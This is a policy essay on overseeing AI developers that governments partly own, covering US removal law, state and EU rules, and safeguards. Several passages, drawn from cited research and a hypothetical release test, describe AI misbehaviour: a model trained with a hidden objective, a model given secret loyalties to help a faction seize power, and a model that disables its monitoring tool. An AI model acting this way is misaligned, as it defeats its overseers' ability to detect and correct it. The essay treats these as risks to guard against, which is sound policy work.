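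The old rule came from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court sided with the commissioner, reasoning that the FTC did work like that of a legislature or a court and exercised none of the president's executive power. Courts at first applied the decision broadly to multi-member commissions and later narrowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

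In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that reduced the independence of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It required them to send their important rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law, but exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates. The next month Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

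Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses, brings lawsuits and enforces about 80 statutes. He concluded that these are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

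An AI regulator that licensed models, fined developers or blocked releases would have the same kinds of power as the FTC, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its head. The ruling leaves open some exceptions, which may include bodies that exercise no executive power. An evaluation body that only tested models and published the results could fairly argue that it qualifies. American law therefore seems to allow an AI regulator to have strong powers or protection from dismissal, but probably not both.

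The Federal Reserve is the other possible exception, because it follows in the tradition of the early national banks. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court, in a separate 5–4 decision, let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continues. An AI regulator could not easily claim a similar history.

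The decision also weakens the bill that Sanders introduced 11 days earlier. The bill protects the members of its fund's commission from dismissal in the same terms that the Court rejected for the FTC. Supporters could argue that voting the fund's shares is different from enforcing laws, and the Court did not define the limits of executive power, but the commission could no longer count on this protection.

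Roberts argues that voters know whom to blame if the president can dismiss every regulator, and that officials free from the president often end up serving members of Congress. That second concern is reasonable for an AI regulator too, since legislators would favour particular companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling turned the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

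Elections are a poor way to hold a president accountable for the most important decision here, which is whether to overrule a regulator to protect the value of a government stake. A dangerous model could be in use for years before the next election, and voters would also be judging the president on everything else.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation, set qualifications for the job, and make the regulator publish test results and the reasons for its decisions. These rules would make it more embarrassing for the president to fire a regulator who resisted, but they would not prevent it.

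### State laws

State attorneys general are harder for a president to influence. Voters elect them in California, New York and Illinois, state legislatures fund them, and no federal official can dismiss them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

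None of these laws gives a state a general power to stop a release. The fines are also small, since a million dollars is 0.02 percent of the revenue that would make a company "very large" under the July FRONTIER text. The reports and audits may be more useful, because they would give outsiders information that a shareholding federal department might prefer to withhold.

The states have their own economic interests in the AI industry. They compete for AI companies' offices and data centres. California also taxes the gains of AI employees who sell their shares, and its public pension funds own stock in large technology companies. But those funds invest very widely, so they have much less reason to want lenient rules than an owner of one developer does.

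#### Would state laws bind a company that the federal government owns?

States cannot regulate the federal government without its consent. Two old bank cases show that whether a partly owned company shares this immunity depends on more than the size of the government's stake.

In 1819, in *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the Second Bank of the United States. The federal government owned only a fifth of the bank, but Congress had created it to carry out federal business. Five years later, the Second Bank sued the Planters' Bank of Georgia, and Georgia's shares did not protect the Planters' Bank from the lawsuit. The Court held that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business.

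A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would look much more like Georgia's investment, so California could almost certainly keep enforcing SB 53 against the company. Large government contracts alone would not change this. In a 1982 tax case from New Mexico, the Supreme Court said that a contractor shares federal immunity only if it is so closely connected to the government that the two cannot realistically be viewed as separate.

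A developer half-owned under the Sanders bill would have a better argument for immunity from state rules, because Congress would have given the fund's directors public goals to pursue through the company. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not require federal facilities, including Tennessee Valley Authority power plants, to get state air-pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly agreed to it. Congress amended the law the following year to require them to comply. Congress could avoid this dispute over a public fund for AI shares by stating in the law creating the fund that state AI rules still apply.

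Congress could also remove the states' power over AI developers, whoever owns them. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The current proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

The executive branch has been less supportive of state AI regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Neither step involved a government stake in an AI developer. But if Commerce later acquired one, its list would include laws that cost money to a company it partly owned.

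### The European Union and Britain

The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models sold in the European Union, wherever their developers are based. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, and restrict their availability in the European market or recall them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American government stake would not exempt OpenAI, though the rules do not cover models used solely for defence or national security.

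These are the strongest powers any existing body has over a frontier model outside its home country. They apply only in Europe, so a recall there would leave the model on sale in the United States. A US government that held shares in the developer would also have another reason to threaten tariffs in response to a fine.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which appoints its head and can instruct it. The Commission also promotes European AI, pays for computing centres and invests in start-ups through its European Innovation Council Fund. The AI Office would therefore fail a strict test of independence. It is still better placed to supervise Mistral than a French ministry would be, because France, whose public investment bank owns part of Mistral, cannot give the Office orders.

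In Britain in 2025, one minister was responsible for promoting, buying and testing AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology housed both the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which had up to £500 million to build up the country's AI industry, partly by investing in companies. That July the department also signed a memorandum with OpenAI on infrastructure, the use of OpenAI's models in public services, and co-operation with the institute.

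The institute has a strong technical staff, and developers have given it access to models before release. But no law protected its independence, and it had no power to block a model. If a minister disliked its findings about a company in the portfolio, the department could have cut its budget or given it a different task instead of overruling it. The conflict of interest was limited in practice because the investments were meant mainly for British start-ups, while the institute mostly tests models from large American developers.

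### Industry self-governance

VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company are also working on different versions of a voluntary system to oversee themselves, outside formal government monitoring.

Ministers cannot dismiss the heads of private bodies, which is an advantage when the government owns shares in a developer. But the developers pay for these bodies and can presumably leave them. If the government held shares in one developer, the others might also hesitate to criticise that developer, because the government buys their products and controls their exports.

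Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect members' plants and compare their performance. Its members include the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The operators had a strong motive to police each other because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the legal power to shut a plant, also backed their efforts. AI developers share the motive, but they compete much more directly than electric utilities do, and no federal AI regulator yet has comparable powers.

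ARI (2026), a letter to senators from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups, argues that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. It asks for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The distinction between the two is less clear once the government owns part of an AI company, so independent audits would matter even more.

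Developers also try to shape the laws that would replace the voluntary system. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. A government with a stake in a developer would be more sympathetic to such lobbying.

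### The bodies compared

None of these bodies passes all five tests. In the United States, the officials who can stop a model answer to the president. Those the president cannot dismiss can do little more than demand reports and seek fines. The EU AI Office can order a recall without American consent, but only in Europe. The table includes the regulator proposed in the July FRONTIER text and shows the British arrangement as it stood in 2025.

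| Body | Who appoints and dismisses its head | Who funds it | Who can instruct it | What it can stop | Does its parent own or promote AI firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Congress, through the department's budget | Commerce Secretary and president | Nothing itself, though Commerce can impose export controls | Yes: Commerce owns Intel shares and promotes American AI |
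| Super Intelligence Force | President | Federal budget | President | Nothing under a frontier AI law; it relies on pressure | Yes: the White House promotes AI and negotiates stakes |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (proposed) | Commerce Secretary | Congress | Commerce Secretary and president | Dangerous models | Yes, as for CAISI |
| State attorneys general | Voters | State legislatures | No federal official | No releases, but they can seek fines | Partly: states court AI firms, and their pension funds own technology shares |
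| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | European Commission | Models on the European market | Yes: the Commission funds AI and invests in start-ups |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Science department | Science department | Ministers | Nothing | Yes: the department had a unit that invested in AI firms |
| Industry bodies | Their own boards or members | Developers | Developers, in practice | Only what members agree to stop | Yes: the developers are the members |

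## Safeguards for a government-owned AI developer

None of the existing bodies looks strong enough to oversee a developer that the government partly owns, so the simplest remedy would be for the government not to hold a stake. Some critics doubt that any rules could keep a government's roles separate once it holds shares. Supporters of public ownership think that government shareholding would itself make AI companies more accountable.

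### Should the government own a stake at all?

The dispute predates AI, going back at least to the 1930s, when Congress created Social Security, the federal pension programme. Senator Arthur Vandenberg supported the programme but worried that a large public portfolio would concentrate too much power in Washington. Many New Deal supporters had similar worries, according to the Hoover Institution, and Congress restricted the programme's reserves to special Treasury securities.

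#### The case against

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that governments should regulate and leave investment to the market. Like Kalash, they worry that a state with shares would regulate less strictly. They add that a purchasing office might favour the government's own company, and that a president could present political pressure as looking after the public's investment. They also doubt that officials can pick the right company, citing old headlines that declared Yahoo had won the search wars.

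Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, point out that investors would look for signs of Washington's approval even if officials acted objectively, and that start-ups would feel pressure to hire lobbyists. This is a good argument against relying only on a legal barrier between owner and regulator, because such a barrier can change what officials do without changing what investors believe.

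R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* adds an argument from the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that it should be abolished. But his argument is about regulation, so it applies equally to a strong AI regulator in a country where the government owns no shares.

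A second essay, R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, claims that even a minority stake gives a government a form of control when it comes with political influence. When production of the A380 airliner ran into trouble in 2006, for example, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's Airbus workers would lose their jobs. The essay concedes that Airbus also became a serious competitor to Boeing. The essay covers only cases in which governments interfered, so it cannot show how often governments with small stakes leave companies alone.

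*Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a column by Michael Bloomberg, the media owner and former mayor of New York, who argues that the public can share in AI's gains without government ownership. He says Americans can buy shares in AI companies once they are on the stock market, and already benefit from uses such as fraud detection and medical research. If the companies pay too little tax, he thinks Washington should fix the tax code. However, households with no money to invest could not share in the gains by buying stock.

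David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, is more worried about government power than about money. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Sacks fears that a government in control of AI could rewrite history, watch the population and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He still wrote that he "could almost support" the Sanders plan as a punishment for AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses.

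#### The case for

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim on the wealth it creates. He also objects to a handful of billionaires deciding its future "with no democratic input". His plan would use the public's shareholder votes to block harmful decisions and, if necessary, slow the technology down. His office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but payments to citizens would shrink if the fund lost value.

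The bill draws on *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax payable in shares. In a passage that Avi-Yonah (2026) quotes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, they describe an advantage over ordinary taxes. A company can report a large profit to its shareholders and none to the tax authority, but this would no longer work if the public held the same shares as everyone else.

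OpenAI's argument is mostly about money. As Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains it, wealth will go to those who "own the robots" as machines do more of the work, so more people need to be owners. OpenAI's fund would include citizens "not invested in financial markets", which answers Bloomberg's suggestion that people buy their own shares. On control, Sam Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer of shares looked more like an attempt to gain favour with the administration.

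A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would add little to household incomes. Iqbal (2026), in *When the State Joins the Cap Table*, values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March 2026 funding round. That would amount to a one-time payment of about $125 for each American. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, each person would get about $6 annually.

A 50 percent stake in every large developer would be worth far more, but the government would have to turn it into cash. Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor otherwise sympathetic to the plan, notes that AI companies typically do not pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares and could eventually run out. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* replies that such a large fund could sell shares regularly without diluting its influence. Both are partly right. If a fund sold a twentieth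 of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. It might still be the largest shareholder, but it would no longer have half the votes.

Avi-Yonah thinks the main benefit of public ownership would be control, and so wants the government to have a golden share in each leading AI company. But a golden share gives the government power only over the company that issued it. A law could give a regulator the same power over every developer, including future ones.

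#### What refusing to own would leave unsolved

The critics' alternative, in which the government buys no shares, would also leave a conflict of interest. Huddleston and DeHaven describe how the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands. The government owned no shares in Anthropic, and it could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. Without shares, the government would have no owner's interest, but it would still be a customer and promoter with a great deal of power, so several of the safeguards below would be worth having anyway.

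Safeguards also weaken the case for government ownership. A fund that leaves safety decisions to a regulator and rarely uses its votes gives up the control Sanders wants. Passing a law would be a better way to control AI, and the government could raise money through taxes. The design below is for a government that has decided to own shares anyway, or has acquired them by rescuing a company. RealClearMarkets' *When the Government Dabbles, Freedom Wobbles* (2025) would limit even these stakes to genuine national security cases in which markets have failed, and would keep them as small as possible, with no control rights.

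### A full design

#### Rules for the owner

A separate fund, created by law, would hold the government's shares. It would sit outside every department that regulates, buys or promotes AI, and its directors would serve fixed terms. This would separate the officials who monitor the share price from those who evaluate the developer's models. But ministers could bypass the fund and deal with the developer directly, as the British Treasury bypassed UK Financial Investments, which managed the government's shares in banks.

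The fund would normally cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so its votes would not change the result. This is more neutral than the government's promise to vote with Intel's board, which helps managers keep their jobs even when other investors want to remove them. The fund would use its own judgement only on a short published list of subjects, such as a sale of the company or a charter change that weakened its safety duties. The list would exclude model releases, because the regulator would decide those. Managers may still try to please a large shareholder, even if it cannot vote against them.

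Ministers could instruct the fund only in writing, and would have to publish each instruction within two working days. An unpublished instruction would have no legal force. If national security required secrecy, the text would go instead to a legislative committee with members from each major party. The purpose is to show who is responsible for a decision. Ministers could get around the rule with hints and phone calls, so the fund, the regulator and the developer would have to record such contacts. Some officials would still leave contacts unrecorded, especially if they hoped the same minister would give them a better job.

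The law would also ban the president, legislators, senior officials and their households from trading shares in AI developers or their main suppliers. Including suppliers matters because an official who knows that a big model is about to get approval could profit by buying a chipmaker's shares instead of the developer's. Federal criminal law already bars most executive officials from working on matters that affect their finances, but it does not cover the president. The ban would not cover tips to friends, and the prosecutors who enforced it would answer to the president.

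Finally, the fund would have to sell its shares on a fixed schedule unless the legislature voted to keep them. The schedule is meant to stop a temporary stake from becoming permanent by neglect, which is also why RealClearMarkets calls for a "hard" exit. The legislature might keep extending the schedule, particularly once voters were receiving payments from the fund. Iqbal also recommends deciding in advance which commitments survive a change of administration, since a new government might not feel bound by its predecessor's promises.

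#### Rules for the regulator

The regulator would belong to a different department from the fund that holds the government's stake, or to none. It would employ its own engineers and have the power to stop a release. A levy on all large developers, set by a formula in the law, would pay for it, so that ministers could not cut its budget after an unwelcome decision. But a legislature could still change the formula, and a regulator funded by half a dozen companies may not want any of them to fail.

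In the United States, the president can probably dismiss the head of a regulator that has the power to forbid AI releases. The law should therefore forbid a release until the regulator has approved it and published its reasons. If silence counted as approval, a president could dismiss the regulator's head, leave the post empty and wait. Requiring explicit approval means the president would have to find someone willing to sign it. That might not be hard, so any reversal of a refusal should take effect only after 14 days, giving opponents time to ask a court to suspend it. A separate evaluation body would run the tests and publish the results. Because it would have no power to approve or forbid a release, courts might let Congress protect its head from dismissal.

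The same tests, limits and deadlines would apply to every developer of comparable models, regardless of who owned it. Kalash adds that a public stake should not bring immunity from competition law, a waiver of liability, preferential purchasing or an automatic rescue. R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* warns that companies with a state shareholder might seek a bailout if an AI bubble burst.

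A rule can apply to every developer and still favour one. For example, the regulator might require tests in a government-certified data centre when only the state's developer has one. Competitors should be able to challenge such rules in court, although some would hesitate to sue a government that is also their customer.

#### Checks from outside

The design needs two kinds of audit. A legislative auditor such as the Government Accountability Office would check the fund, its contacts with ministers and the government's contracts with the developer. Technical auditors would examine the model itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why they need more than a chance to ask the model questions. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found the objective, but a team that could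 only talk to the model did not. A developer might refuse that access to protect trade secrets, and an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract might not insist.

Employees of the developer, the fund, the regulator and the departments that buy AI would have a protected right to report problems directly to the legislature. They may be the only people who know that a test was rigged or that a minister privately intervened. But retaliation is hard to prove, and AI employees may have much of their wealth in the company's shares. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. A whistleblower law should void such terms.

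### Hazards special to AI

#### Secret work

Safety evidence may come from military or intelligence agencies that cannot publish it. Suppose an agency tested a new model on a classified network and found that the model did not stop when ordered to. The regulator would need to know this before approving the public version, but secrecy rules might prevent the agency from sharing the finding. If the government owned shares in the developer, the same secrecy would also protect the price of those shares.

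The developer might not know about misuse either, because government contracts often forbid it to retain any data, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The paper also reports that an executive order gives parts of the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This early access could produce useful warnings if someone outside the agency sees them.

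Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that agencies log their use of AI and that the law treat these logs as federal records. Software could flag suspicious behaviour to a legislative committee or a court that handles secret cases. For a part-owned developer, agencies should also have to report any finding of dangerous behaviour to regulator staff with security clearances, who could publish the number of findings without the details. An agency could still evade this duty by deciding an incident was not dangerous, so the legislature's auditors would need clearances too.

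#### The state as the largest customer

A large government contract can add a lot to the value of even a small government stake. Suppose investors value a developer at 20 times its yearly revenue, and the government signs a contract worth $1 billion a year. If investors expect the contract to last, the company's value could rise by $20 billion, and a 5 percent stake would gain $1 billion on paper. The fund's gain would equal what the buying department spends in a year, which could make an unnecessary contract look free. The multiple of 20 is invented, but any high valuation has a similar effect.

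Kalash recommends open tenders with an audit trail. Officials should also have to ignore the value of the government's shares when they compare bids. That rule would not help if only one company's product met the tender's technical requirements.

Dependence is the harder problem, because a government that runs essential services on one model may be afraid to stop it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They point out that two weapons makers are not really independent if both build on the same developer's AI. Kalash also suggests contracts that keep essential services running if a developer fails, with a third party holding the developer's safety documents and other essential material in escrow. The government could then let the developer go bankrupt, or the regulator could withdraw the developer's model, with less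 disruption.

#### A model that serves those in office

Cheng and Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that national security concerns would lead the US government to take control of advanced AI gradually. They thought a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Events in 2026, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models and the talks about government stakes, broadly fit their prediction. Gradual control makes safeguards harder to design, because there may never be a single law or deal to attach them to.

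Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this as one way soldiers and police keep a government connected to human values. Forethought gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. An AI system that replaced them would refuse orders only if someone had built it to.

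Davidson and colleagues examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of state might openly push for military or administrative AI that put the leader's commands first. Someone with access to the training process might instead give a model a secret loyalty, so that it passed its tests and followed the law until it had an opportunity to help whoever it secretly served. A few people might also keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan campaigns, find gaps in the constitution or break into other systems. The analysis concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in these areas, and it does not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power this way.

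Even without attempting a coup, a government could use its influence over a developer to get a model that planned the ruling party's campaigns better than the opposition's, or that described government policy slightly too favorably. According to Forethought, an executive order already requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. These are sensible aims, but the administration decides whether a model meets them, and a developer it partly owned would have an extra reason to accept the administration's idea of neutrality.

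Separating the fund from the regulator does little about this, because both may answer to the same president. The remedies have to reach people outside the government:

- The developer should publish the rules that its models follow, including any differences in the government's version. Secret military parts would go to legislators from all major parties.
- Independent auditors should search each model for hidden loyalties before an important agency uses it.
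- Opposition legislators, courts and auditors should get models as capable as the ones the head of state uses for strategy and analysis.

Davidson and colleagues also prefer partnerships with private companies to full nationalisation, and several developers to one. They admit that "a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations", but think some would be harder for a leader to remove alone, such as contract terms that the software enforces. Those terms protect the public only while the developer can refuse the government's demands. A government that could appoint the developer's board might have the terms rewritten, which is another reason to limit the fund's votes.

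### One release decision, made twice

Suppose the government owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion. Evaluators give the developer's new model 400 chances to switch off a tool that monitors it. The model does so six times, or 1.5 percent of the time. The previous model did so twice in 400 trials.

With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half a percent to a little over 3 percent, and the increase from two cases to six could easily be chance. Another 4,000 trials would settle whether it was, but they would take ten days. A domestic rival plans to release a model in a week. That same week, the military will choose a supplier for a $2 billion contract, and it will consider only models cleared for release.

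#### One department owns, tests and buys

The department's secretary receives three messages. The evaluators ask for ten more days. The investment office warns that a late launch could cut the developer's value by 4 percent, which would cost the government $4 billion on paper. The purchasing office says it prefers this model and does not want to lose it.

The secretary can get the release approved without ordering anyone to ignore the evidence, because the department has no published limit for this behaviour. This leaves the secretary free to choose what to compare the result with, and the secretary asks whether the new model is significantly worse than the old one. The evaluators answer truthfully that 400 trials do not show that it is. The next day, the department approves the release and announces that testing found no significant increase in risk.

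The decision may turn out well, since the true rate may be low. But the evaluators needed to determine whether the model was safe enough, and they answered a different question. Outsiders would see only the announcement. If the model later caused harm, an investigator would find a sound statistical statement and no proof that the shares or the contract had affected anything.

#### The full design

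Under the full design, the regulator has already published a limit of 1 percent for this test. It had to choose and defend this number itself before anyone knew which company it would hurt. The evaluation body reports that the result is consistent with rates above and below the limit, so the law requires more trials before the release.

The fund cannot intervene because it has no authority over releases, and its managers record a call from worried treasury officials. Officials who know about the test may not trade the shares. The military can extend the deadline by ten days for all bidders and publish its reason, or it can buy from the rival, but it cannot ask the regulator for an exception. The rival's model must pass the same test, so it may also be delayed.

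If the model switches off the tool in 60 of the 4,000 further trials, the rate is clearly above 1 percent, so the regulator refuses approval and the developer has to retrain the model. If the model switches it off in only 24, the rate is clearly below the limit and the regulator approves the release. The design has then delayed the developer by ten days, and perhaps lost it the contract, to prevent a harm that was unlikely. A government that adopts these rules has to accept that this will sometimes happen.

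The pressure would be greater if the rival were foreign. The regulator could keep the foreign model off the domestic market but could not stop its release elsewhere, and ministers would say that waiting only helped another country.

#### Who could still override the regulator

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on civilian control of AI, offers a useful test for arrangements like this. Dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every remedy. The test is to list the checks on a bad decision, identify who could defeat each one, and find the smallest group that could defeat them all. The table applies the test to the United States, assuming that the regulator has refused approval.

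| Check under the full design | Who could defeat it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator refuses approval | The president, by replacing its head | A dismissal, new published reasons and a 14-day wait |
| The evaluation body publishes the test result | Congress, by cutting its funds; the president too, if courts do not protect its head | A missing report |
| The developer itself decides to hold the model back | The president, through contracts or export controls | Possibly nothing |
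| A court suspends the new approval | Congress, by exempting the model from the law | A public vote |
| A congressional committee investigates | The leaders of the majority party | No hearing |

If one department owns the developer, tests its models and buys them, its secretary can decide alone. With all the safeguards in place, a president acting alone could replace the regulator's head and pressure the developer, but would still have to get past the courts. Defeating every check would normally take a president and a majority in both chambers of Congress.

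The courts might not block the release in time. Judges often defer to a regulator on technical questions, and the new head could write plausible reasons for approval, especially if the test result was close to the limit. The law would also have to specify who may sue, and the Constitution requires that person to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a model has harmed anyone. A competitor that had to delay its own model under the same limit would probably have the best case. If nobody got a court order within the 14 days, the developer could release the model.
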